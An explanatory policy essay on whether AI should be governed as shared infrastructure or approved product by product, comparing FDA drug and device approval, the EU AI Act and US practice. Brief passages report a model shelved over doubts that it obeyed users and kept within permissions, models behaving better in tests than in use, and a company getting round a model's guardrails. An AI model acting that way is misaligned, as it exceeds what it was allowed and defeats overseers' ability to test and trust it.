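# Governing AI as infrastructure rather than approving it product by product

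## What it means to call AI infrastructure

Much of the law on artificial intelligence (AI) treats it as a product, like a medicine or a car. A firm makes a system, tests it, perhaps shows the results to a regulator, and puts it on the market. In recent years some scholars, many of them lawyers, have argued that this approach leaves out much of how AI now reaches people. They compare AI with power grids, city streets or the air, which many people share and few can avoid, and look to the laws that govern those things for guidance.

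A warehouse worker who has never opened a chatbot may still be affected by AI. If she applies for a supervisor's job, software may rank her application before a recruiter reads it. If she breaks her wrist, her insurer's software may sort the claim, and when she looks up how to appeal against the insurer's decision, a search engine's models choose which pages she sees first. All this can happen without her buying any AI, accepting any terms of use or knowing which firms made it. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar person who has never used ChatGPT but whose insurance claim, social media feed or wait in an emergency department may still depend on an algorithm.

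A regulator that wants to protect her could inspect the hiring software, the insurer's system or the search engine, or it could target a model that two of them share. Each choice leads towards a different kind of law.

### When something becomes infrastructure

One influential definition of infrastructure came out of a failed software project. In the early 1990s, computer scientists built the Worm Community System, a shared digital library for some 1,400 biologists who study a nematode worm. *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) reports on interviews and visits at 25 of the laboratories. Most of the biologists said they liked the system, but most had not signed on to it, and some turned to the new World Wide Web instead.

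Star and Ruhleder concluded that nothing is infrastructure by itself. It becomes infrastructure in relation to somebody's routine work, so they ask when something is infrastructure rather than what infrastructure is. To a cook, the water supply is part of making dinner. To a plumber, the same pipes are the thing being worked on, and to a city planner they are a variable in a calculation. Infrastructure has eight features. It sits inside other structures, supports a task without having to be reassembled each time, and reaches beyond one site or occasion. Newcomers learn it as they join a group, and it shapes the group's habits and is shaped by them. It connects to other tools through standards. It is built on what already exists, as optical fibre follows old railway lines, and people notice it when it breaks.

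AI already looks like infrastructure to a recruiter whose screen simply shows a ranked list each morning, because the recruiter relies on it to do the job. Star and Ruhleder's definition is less useful for understanding the warehouse worker, who is affected by AI's output more than she uses it.

Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova University, defines infrastructure in economic terms. *On the Infrastructural Nature of NPUs* (networks, platforms and utilities) restates three criteria from his 2012 book on the subject. Many people can use the resource at once, at least until demand gets heavy. People want it mainly as an input to something else they make or do. The things they make or do with it vary widely, from private goods to public and social ones. An electricity grid meets all three criteria, since it serves a toaster and a computer, a big store and a pizzeria, on the same terms.

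Frischmann argues that users pay for infrastructure according to what they themselves expect to gain, so the price doesn't reflect the effects on everyone else, including people who never use it. He mostly has benefits in mind, but the same reasoning applies to harms. An insurer pays for AI to handle claims faster, but the price doesn't reflect the harm to a woman with a broken wrist whose claim is wrongly refused.

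AI meets Frischmann's criteria unevenly. A trained model is easy to share because it is "just a file of numbers", as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put it in a speech transcribed in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, and copying a file costs next to nothing. The chips and electricity needed to run the model are not easy to share, and Altman complained in the same speech that OpenAI never has enough capacity. The third criterion covers a model that can write, translate and sort claims, but not a program that only reads one kind of X-ray.

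AI also differs from Frischmann's grid. The grid's owner has no say in what a toaster does, and Frischmann values that freedom. A model's maker, however, influences the output of every service that depends on the model by choosing its training data and training method. Georgetown law professor Julie Cohen argues in *Public Utility for What?* (2026) that all infrastructure constrains its users as well as enabling them, and that digital infrastructure does so more flexibly than physical infrastructure. Controlling a road lets someone direct the traffic on that road, while controlling mapping data lets them steer people through a whole city.

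Cohen takes the phrase "transparent to use" from Star and Ruhleder. Infrastructure is transparent to use when people are so used to it that they no longer notice it, and they find out how much they depend on it only when it breaks down. This is nearly the opposite of transparency in law, where a system is transparent if outsiders can see how it works. Unlike a blackout, which everyone in a city notices at once, an AI failure can go unnoticed by the people it affects. When software wrongly ranks an application at the bottom, the applicant sees what looks like an ordinary rejection.

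### One model, several services

An AI service consists of layers, together called the AI stack. The bottom layer is specialised chips. The next is cloud computing, in which the owners of data centres rent out the use of these chips. Models run in the data centres, and the applications that people and firms use run on the models.

To build an AI model, a developer fills a data centre with chips and runs them for weeks or months on a huge body of text and other data. This process, called training, produces the model, which is a file of numbers. Using the model to answer a question is called inference, and each use takes far less computing than training. The developer then sells access, directly or through a cloud company, and charges by the token, a small chunk of text.

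Suppose three customers buy access to the same AI model. A software company builds it into a tool that ranks job applicants, an insurer uses it to sort claims, and a hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes. One model can serve all three because it is a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and which others can build into their own services. The model's maker is a provider, a firm that supplies a model or an AI system. The software company is also a provider, although it did not train the model. A warehouse firm that uses the hiring tool is a deployer, as are the insurer and the hospital. If the maker replaces the model with a new version, all three services may behave differently the next day.

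The stack is a simplification, and Cohen objects that it tends to hide the very large datasets behind the models. She holds that these datasets are becoming infrastructure in their own right and that lawmakers should consider them separately from the models. In her view, most governance proposals focus on models and their uses and neglect the data.

### Exposure, and the timing of rules

Parikh and colleagues, who work mainly in public health, borrow a distinction from air pollution research between the concentration of a pollutant in shared air and the dose one person takes in. By analogy, ambient exposure to AI is contact that comes through institutions and shared information, whether or not a person chooses it. Personal exposure is direct and voluntary, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. The warehouse worker has a lot of ambient exposure but no personal exposure.

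Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy has limits. AI can help as well as harm, so less of it is not always better. Polluted air stays roughly where it is, while one model update can affect millions of people wherever they live. The distinction between personal and ambient exposure still points to different remedies. Education and habits suit personal exposure, but ambient exposure calls for regulation, because teaching the warehouse worker to write better chatbot prompts would not help her.

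Rules also differ in when they apply. Before-the-fact rules, such as compulsory tests and licences, apply before a firm releases a system or an organisation starts to use it. After-the-fact rules, such as accident reporting, recalls and lawsuits, apply once the system is in use or has done harm. With a layered service, it is hard to say when "before" ends. The maker might release its model in January, the software company launch its hiring tool in April and the warehouse firm start using the tool in June, and by August the maker may have replaced the underlying model.

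### How many people and firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of American businesses every two weeks, and its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026. The share had risen to 24.6% by the round covering late September and early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, with 69% of firms actively using AI.

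Part of the gap comes from firm size. Small firms are numerous and use AI less, so a count of firms understates how many people work at one that uses it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper by researchers for the Census Bureau, found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function around the turn of 2026, but 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison averaged the Bureau's recent survey rounds by firm size and found that about 41% of firms with 250 or more staff used AI, compared with between 21% and 34% in the smaller size groups.

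The wording of the question accounts for some of the rest. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and in September 2025 about 12% of the largest firms said yes. It then began asking about use in any business function, and by February 2026 the figure was around 30%. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, which will further complicate comparison.

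AI use is also more widespread than intensive. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. A system that a firm could switch off without much trouble is not yet infrastructure for that firm in Star and Ruhleder's sense.

The largest figure for individual use is for ChatGPT, which had 1.2 billion weekly users, an OpenAI executive said on 2 November 2026, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). In a US survey that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 57% of adults used generative AI, which produces text or images, for at least one personal purpose. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI.

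All these surveys count buyers and users of AI, but not the applicants, patients and claimants on whom somebody else uses it, and that number matters most to the infrastructure argument. The closest figure is indirect. Parikh and colleagues cite an American Medical Association survey in which two-thirds of US physicians reported using AI in their clinical work, which exposes their patients to AI whether or not the patients use it themselves.

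### A product, or a condition people live in

Critics sometimes underrate the case for treating AI as a product. A model has a maker, a name and a release date. In his speech, Altman dated OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, to 16 months earlier and named 5.4 as the latest. Testers can examine a given version, the maker can withdraw it, and the company that profits from it has the means to fix it. If an application has one purpose, such as flagging tumours on a scan, a regulator can also measure its error rate before any patient depends on it.

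Other features of AI fit that picture badly. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot list its uses at release because its customers have not thought of them yet. Versions change often. Effects depend on where an organisation puts the system and what it replaces. They also spread between people. Parikh and colleagues point out that when an algorithm learns from what one user does, it can change what that user's friends see. In these respects, AI resembles the conditions people live and work in, and its effects can add up across many systems even if each would pass its own test.

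The economist Jason Potts takes this view furthest in *Governing Hyperobjects*, which classes AI with global warming as a "hyperobject", the philosopher Tim Morton's word for a thing so spread out in space and time that nobody can see it whole. Potts concludes that states cannot regulate AI in the ordinary sense, and puts his hopes in decentralised rule-making, some of it written into software. That goes too far, because air pollution is also spread out, and governments have cut it partly by limiting what each chimney may emit. Potts also grants that a regulator can pick out and contain any particular AI system as an ordinary object, which is most of what the product framing requires.

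"Product" mostly fits a version of a model, while "infrastructure" mostly fits the conditions created by the many decisions institutions make with such systems. The warehouse worker encounters AI only through those decisions. Many of them are made with systems older and narrower than ChatGPT. Parikh and colleagues observe that ambient exposure often comes from predictive systems that score risks or allocate resources, whereas people tend to use generative AI directly and by choice. Worries about dependence on a few shared models therefore don't necessarily apply to every algorithm that turns down a claim.

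### Where the framing came from

Scholars reached the comparison from different fields. Star and Ruhleder's article belongs to the study of how people work with technology. Frischmann's criteria come from the economics of shared resources, and *Networks, Platforms, and Utilities*, a 2022 legal textbook, builds on them. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) draw on urban theory. Their paper, *Position: The Right to AI*, starts from Henri Lefebvre's 1968 idea that residents have a right to shape their city, and claims a similar right over AI as "societal infrastructure". It identifies infrastructure by its broad impact, essential role in daily life and need for collective management. The third criterion comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the dispute is over whether the public should manage AI collectively.

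By October 2026 the utility version was common enough that *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman 2026) could cite both the socialist magazine *Jacobin* and a *Reuters* commentary as suggesting it. Ganesh Sitaraman, a Vanderbilt law professor who co-wrote the textbook, also quotes Altman. Altman told infrastructure investors in Washington in March 2026 that he foresaw "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water", which people would buy on a meter from companies such as his. He hoped the next generation would not think about it, which is close to what Cohen means by transparent to use.

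Altman and the lawyers mean different things by "utility". The meter Altman describes is a way of charging, whereas public utility law has tests for which businesses it covers and places duties on them. Altman did say that society should set the limits on AI through the democratic process, and that AI companies were moving into a "critical infrastructure role". He also warned that decisions almost always go badly when society rations scarce computing by central planning.

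If AI is partly a product and partly a condition, four bodies of law offer models for governing it. Approval regulation makes a firm run tests, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow the next step, such as sale. Public utility regulation allows an essential service to have only a few suppliers, but requires them to charge fair prices, treat customers equally and meet a duty to serve. Environmental law limits both the total pollution in a shared environment and what each source may add to it, and often requires a published study of likely effects before a decision. Urban planning and building codes use plans, permits and inspections to control what people build and where.

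## How approval before release works and what it assumes

Most proposals to approve AI before release are modeled on drug approval. Shibu's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called for an approval system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In remarks carried by IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton said that nobody can invent a drug and simply start selling it, because the maker has to convince the FDA. He thought this takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and he wanted AI companies to face at least a similar requirement.

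"An FDA for AI" can mean almost any kind of strict oversight, but Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in their paper of that name, define approval regulation more narrowly. The regulator must be able to require tests and to block a firm's next step based on the results. This definition excludes rules that make firms report test results but give nobody the power to refuse permission, and licences that firms can get without testing anything.

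### From molecule to medicine

The FDA's rules apply more to a particular molecule than to the company that makes it. The FDA describes twelve steps, starting with animal tests. The company, called the sponsor, then files an application proposing how to test the drug on people, so the FDA has a record of the molecule before any volunteer takes it.

Phase 1 of human trials usually involves 20 to 80 people, mostly healthy, and tests for basic toxicity. Phase 2 gives the drug to up to about 300 patients, and Phase 3 to several hundred to about 3,000. The FDA learns the results at roughly the same time as the sponsor.

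The sponsor then submits a new drug application. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept it for review. If it does, a team of doctors, chemists, statisticians and other specialists reviews the evidence. Inspectors visit the factory, and the sponsor has to show that the product it will sell is the same as the one it tested. No drug is free of side effects, so "safe" means that the benefits appear to outweigh the known risks. The FDA also reviews the label, which tells doctors what the drug is for and what might go wrong. It then either approves the drug or sends the sponsor a letter explaining the problems.

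The FDA grants some drugs for life-threatening illnesses accelerated approval based on an early sign that probably predicts a benefit, such as less HIV in the blood. The company must continue its studies after the drug goes on sale, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if those studies don't confirm the benefit.

Regulators often order further studies of ordinary drugs too. They collect reports of side effects, and they can change a label or take a drug off the market. Companies are less diligent after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the makers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies (31%).

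### Why the tests and the veto need each other

Carpenter and Ezell argue that the FDA's power to demand tests and its power to block drugs strengthen each other. The FDA can set detailed rules for trials because it needs the results to make its decision, and companies follow the rules because they need that decision. If the FDA couldn't block drugs, companies would have little reason to run tests its way, and if it couldn't demand tests, it would have to guess which drugs to block.

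The regulator usually wants more proof than the company does, so companies test more than they otherwise would. This testing accounts for most of the cost of approval, and the agency's decision adds little. Drug companies also make much of their profit from their newest products, so they will soon need to apply again. This gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, even when dealing with it about drugs already on sale.

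AI companies also run tests, and sometimes act on the results. According to IT之家, OpenAI had shelved its latest model by October 2026 after tests raised doubts about whether the model obeyed users and kept within its permissions. OpenAI made that decision itself, and a competitor with the same results could have released its model.

### Two ways to get the decision wrong

A regulator can make the mistake of approving a harmful or useless product, or of refusing or delaying a good one. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, argues that the FDA has much more to fear from the first mistake. Newspapers write about the identifiable victims of a bad drug, while people who die waiting for a good one go unnoticed in an "invisible graveyard". On this view, a sensible official who wants to keep her job will delay too much.

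Whether the FDA's standard is too strict depends on the disease. The usual standard for a trial allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive*, calculated what the limit should be if regulators weighed the harm to patients from approving useless drugs against the harm from rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, the best limit was 27.9%, so the FDA's standard was far too strict. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%, so the standard was too lax. FEE's article relied on an early version of this work to call the FDA "far too conservative", which fits the result for pancreatic cancer but not the one for prostate cancer.

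The number of approvals also doesn't show whether a regulator is too cautious. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* criticizes the FDA for approving 46 new drugs in 2025, down from 50 in 2024, although companies were testing many more. The drop might mean the agency was too cautious, or that more of the drugs didn't work.

Delaying a good product and approving a bad one can both do more harm when the product is a general-purpose model. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a leading model could do more harm than delaying a treatment, since it would hold up scan reading, fraud detection and everything else the model could do. But the harm from a bad approval would spread just as widely. Isakov and colleagues also did their calculation separately for each disease, whereas a general-purpose model has no single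 use to base a calculation on. An error rate that is fine for drafting letters may be unacceptable for refusing insurance claims, yet a single approval decision has to cover both.

### Six conditions, and how AI measures up

Carpenter and Ezell list six assumptions behind drug approval. There is an identifiable unit to approve, and identifiable firms are responsible for it. Scientists know how to measure its risks. The regulator can see tests taking place and products being developed. Finally, the industry's structure and surrounding institutions make all this easier.

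Unlike a drug's molecule, an AI model may change after approval. In 2023, R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* observed that companies were updating AI systems weekly or even daily. Customers also change models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on their own data, or by connecting them to tools such as a database of job applicants. Carpenter and Ezell point out that either change can alter the risks, and that nobody has settled which changes make a new product. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, describes how the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Fable 5 in June 2026. The model returned under the same name, but with new guardrails that passed requests to weaker models more often, so customers were getting a different system. Changes like these also make evidence harder to combine.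 Doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients on one drug, but a fault in one customised version of a model may not exist in the others.

The firms that train the largest models are easier to find, because few companies can afford to do it. Further down, a regulator would face thousands of software companies and deployers, many of which lack the expertise, or the inside information about the model, to test it properly. Some developers also publish their models as open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, argues that Americans could still download such models from abroad if US companies needed permission to release theirs. The regulator would have no sponsor to hold to account for those foreign models.

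AI does worst on measuring risk. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have standard ways to detect the damage and estimate how likely it is. AI developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, so they mostly find the kinds of failure they thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than it does in use. Anthropic said it had tested Fable 5 with government officials, who assured it that the model was safe. Another company then found a way round the guardrails.

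Generative AI complicates approval even for products with one job, whose errors are easier to count. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the FDA was considering whether to require some medical devices that use generative AI to show competence at clinical tasks, much as clinicians do. The agency's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

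Drug trials are hard to hide because they take place in clinics, on registered molecules, and outside scientists help to design them. In the 2000s, FDA inspectors checked 300 to 400 trial investigators a year, comparing their reports with patients' medical records. But AI companies do much of their testing on their own computers and may never write it up. US agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, by Carpenter and Ezell's count. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that evaluates AI models, has a budget of $15 million and that companies take part voluntarily.

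Secretly developing a drug for the mass market is difficult, partly because insurers pay only for treatments they recognise. Training a very large model is also hard to hide, because it ties up a data centre for weeks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before such training runs and later submit a risk assessment. Eventually, regulators might have to approve the runs in advance, as they do rocket launches. These rules would cover large training runs but not the cheaper changes that customers make to models afterwards. Control over training matters more for AI than for drugs because a model can be dangerous even if its maker never releases it, since a thief can copy it.

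The last condition is that people outside the drug company can still refuse an approved drug. Doctors have a duty to their patients and can decline to prescribe it, and insurers can decline to pay for it. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls this a second line of defence and finds little like it in AI, where the user is often an employer, a bank or the police, and the person affected has less power. When the warehouse worker applies for promotion, her employer chooses the hiring software to suit itself, and she has no equivalent of a doctor to choose it on her behalf.

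Carpenter and Ezell think the two most serious of these problems are enforcing the tests and restrictions and the lack of anything like the large samples and well-defined risks of drug trials. They do not think approval of AI is impossible. The FDA's system took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let officials act only against drugs already on sale. In 1938, after a medicine called sulfanilamide elixir killed more than a hundred people, Congress required proof of safety before sale. In 1962 it also required proof that drugs work.

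### How much a clean test record proves

Even perfect tests would not rule out rare failures. Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails less than about once in every 1,000 uses. If people use it a million times a day, that still allows up to about 1,000 failures a day.

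The true rate could be much lower, or even zero. But to be equally confident that there will be no more than one failure a day, the tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

Tests before release can miss rare harms, in drugs as well as AI models. Phase 3 drug trials enroll up to about 3,000 people, so a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a one in four chance of appearing. The FDA told Congress in 2005 that it could not anticipate every effect of a drug from the trials before approval, which is one reason it monitors drugs afterwards. A company can run three million tests on a model far more easily than it can recruit three million patients, but someone still has to judge the answers, and the tests have to resemble real use. If a tool for ranking job applicants has been tested only on tidy, invented CVs, error-free results reveal little about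 how it handles real ones. Strictly, the test count should also restart from zero when the maker updates the model.

### The case for approving first

The AI Now Institute drew its lessons from a workshop of former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, but it makes a strong case for acting before sale. A regulator has the most leverage at that stage because the company needs its approval. Once the product is selling, a large technology company may treat a fine as just another cost. The regulator also has to find the harm. AI Now says that US officials often start investigating only after a press report or a whistleblower's complaint, and may finish too late to repair the damage. Requiring approval before sale puts the burden of proof on the company instead.

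Approval before release also produces evidence that would not otherwise exist. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who advised AI Now, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until the FDA gave companies a reason to find out. AI Now wants the same for AI, with regulators asking both whether a system works and whether it is dangerous. Red-teaming looks only for faults and lets the company choose what to measure. A regulator could require the maker of insurance claims software to show how often it refuses valid claims, which the insurers buying it may never have asked.

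Some harm cannot be undone. Sexton, an adviser at the think tank Third Way, worries about models that could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a sophisticated cyberattack. He admits that such catastrophes are still theoretical but says the capabilities are real, especially in cybersecurity. A lawsuit is little use after a catastrophe, and a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Carpenter and Ezell mostly favour learning from lighter rules first, but accept that this could fail if the worst harm came early.

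These arguments favour approving different things. The need for evidence is a good reason to require approval for applications, where a regulator can say what success looks like. AI Now thinks the FDA's approach works best there. It doubts that anyone could approve a general-purpose model in the same way, because nobody knows all its uses, and suggests looking to financial regulation instead. The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to require approval for the model itself, despite the difficulty, but only for the few models powerful enough to cause such harm.

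### Delay, entry barriers and capture

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that AI spans many fields. Judging software for cars takes different expertise from judging software for music, and the agencies that already oversee each industry have that expertise. The institute argues that a single AI agency would end up regulating the whole economy. AI Now prefers approving applications, which partly addresses this objection because existing agencies could do the approving.

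Speed is a harder problem. R Street argues that many assessments would be out of date before they were finished. Castro notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while companies often develop new models in months. Sexton, who supports mandatory review, accepts that government agencies can be slow. But agencies can speed up. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which commits to review deadlines in return. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) predicts that an AI scheme would necessarily be more agile than older ones. How agile it was would depend on which updates needed new approval. If few did, companies could move quickly, but the product in use would gradually become different from the one the regulator had tested.

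Approval may also protect the companies that already dominate. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the costs far more easily than a start-up. R Street was suspicious of how warmly senators received Sam Altman in 2023 when he asked them for an agency to license powerful AI. Regulators could respond by requiring approval only for the most powerful models, which are already so expensive to train that the cost of testing is unlikely to be what keeps rivals out. But Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works only in an industry with few firms. If they are right, a regulator would have some reason to accept a market that stayed concentrated.

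The fees that sped up FDA reviews also raise concern about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. AI Now cites an estimate that the fees fund 65% of the FDA's work, and the agency has to report to companies on how it spends the money. FDA staff helped Biogen revise its trials of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug. The agency then approved the drug on questionable evidence that it worked, according to a congressional investigation described in Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Interactions with Industry Under the Microscope*. An AI regulator could face an additional conflict of interest, because it might have to rent computing power for its tests from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which sell AI themselves.

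Politicians can also capture a regulator. A statement to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) accused the FDA of going back on its own guidance about a gene therapy for Huntington's disease and demanding a new trial. The agency also needed to hire thousands of staff to fill critical gaps. Castro fears that governments would use approval to punish AI companies they disliked. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, shares that fear and opposes FDA-style approval of AI. Yet he thinks the informal pressure the White House put on AI companies in 2026 may be worse, because a formal process set up by Congress would at least require published reasons and allow companies to appeal.

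## Approval applied to AI: medical devices, the EU, China and the United States

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and China already check some AI systems before people can use them. The FDA clears medical devices for a stated purpose. The EU's AI Act covers a system and its intended use, and China's internet regulator keeps a register of public services. In June 2026 the US government began deciding case by case whether particular models could stay on sale. Only some of these schemes count as approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense, which requires a regulator that can both demand tests and block the next step.

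### Medical devices, one use at a time

When the warehouse worker has her broken wrist X-rayed, the clinic may use software to look for the fracture. That software is a medical device, so its maker needs the FDA's permission to sell it. The FDA does not regulate the software her insurer uses to refuse her claim, because it is not a medical device.

Makers have three main routes to market. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and resembles drug approval, because the maker must show, usually with clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective. De Novo classification is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The third route, called 510(k) after a section of the law, is much easier. The maker must show, often without a clinical trial, that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the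 same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety.

Almost all AI devices take the easier route, 510(k). IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, a software vendor's analysis of the FDA's list, counted 1,614 entries as of 5 September 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) went through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, the agency authorised ten AI devices in the first ten years after 1995, and 253 in 2024.

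About three-quarters of the entries are for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). A July 2026 study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, found few devices in many specialties that treat large numbers of patients. Images suit this kind of regulation because a maker can collect old scans, ask specialists to mark the right answers and count how often the software agrees with them.

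OsteoDetect, a program that marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays, went through this process in 2018. Its maker, Imagen, tested the software on 1,000 existing images and also had 24 clinicians review 200 past cases. Both studies suggested that the software helped clinicians find fractures. Neither study followed new patients to see whether using the software improved their recovery. OsteoDetect had no predicate, so it took the De Novo route, and makers of later fracture detectors could then cite it as their predicate.

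Outsiders often cannot tell how strong the evidence for a device was. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries for 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by mid-2023. Of these summaries, 46.7% did not describe the study design and 95.5% gave no demographic information about the patients. The FDA may have seen more evidence than the summaries contain, but a hospital deciding whether a device will work on its own patients usually has to rely on the summaries.

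Lin and colleagues found that makers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices, or 5.8%. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar share in a larger group, 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most involved products without documented clinical validation. A recall can be as minor as a software correction, so these figures don't mean that 6% of the devices were dangerous. They also leave out faults that nobody noticed. Still, some of the faults found within a year might have shown up in a more realistic test before sale.

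The FDA can authorise some changes to a medical device in advance. In 2022 Congress let device makers submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, the tests each change must pass and the likely effects on safety. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness need a new application.

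This works when a maker controls its own software and can foresee how it will change. It would be much harder for a device built on another company's general-purpose model, because the device maker cannot write a plan for updates that the other company has not yet decided on. The FDA has not yet had to rule on such a device. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that, as of September 2026, the agency had authorised none that used generative AI or a large language model.

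### The EU lets most makers check themselves

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and follows the EU's usual approach to the safety of products such as toys and lifts. It bans a short list of practices and sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are built into products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery. Others stand alone and serve a listed purpose, such as hiring, education, credit or law enforcement. The tool that ranks the warehouse worker's application belongs to the second group.

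Before selling such a tool, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does this itself. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark found on many European products and enters the system in an EU database. Independent assessors, called notified bodies, take part in assessing some biometric systems and products whose existing rules require them, including many medical devices.

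The provider can put the hiring tool on sale without a regulator's agreement. National authorities can later ask for the paperwork and order the tool off the market, so the provider has a reason to take the assessment seriously. But this is not approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense, because the company that wants to sell the tool also decides whether the tool has passed the assessment.

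A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change not planned for in the first assessment that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A system that keeps learning can change within limits set in advance, much as under the FDA's change plans, but for most stand-alone systems no regulator has agreed to those limits. If the maker of the underlying model replaces it, the company that sells the hiring tool must judge whether its own product has been substantially modified.

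Nobody yet knows how well this works, because the high-risk rules have not started. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervising and assessing systems. The European Commission also heard in its consultations that countries had been slow to designate the assessment bodies. Even a self-assessment scheme depends on standards and public bodies, and many of these were not ready.

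The delay matters more because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is mostly exempt until its design changes significantly. A company could launch a hiring tool in 2027 and avoid the new duties for as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Only public authorities' systems have a final deadline, which is 2030.

The Omnibus also narrows which systems count as high-risk. AI in a regulated product may count if it is a "safety component", and the new definition depends on the purpose the provider intends for it. AI intended only for convenience or efficiency does not qualify, even inside a regulated machine. The change spares harmless features from heavy paperwork, but it also gives companies some control over whether the rules apply to them.

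General-purpose models have separate rules, since they have no single purpose to assess. Since August 2025 their makers have had to document the models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Makers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They must notify the Commission of such models, but they don't need its permission to release them.

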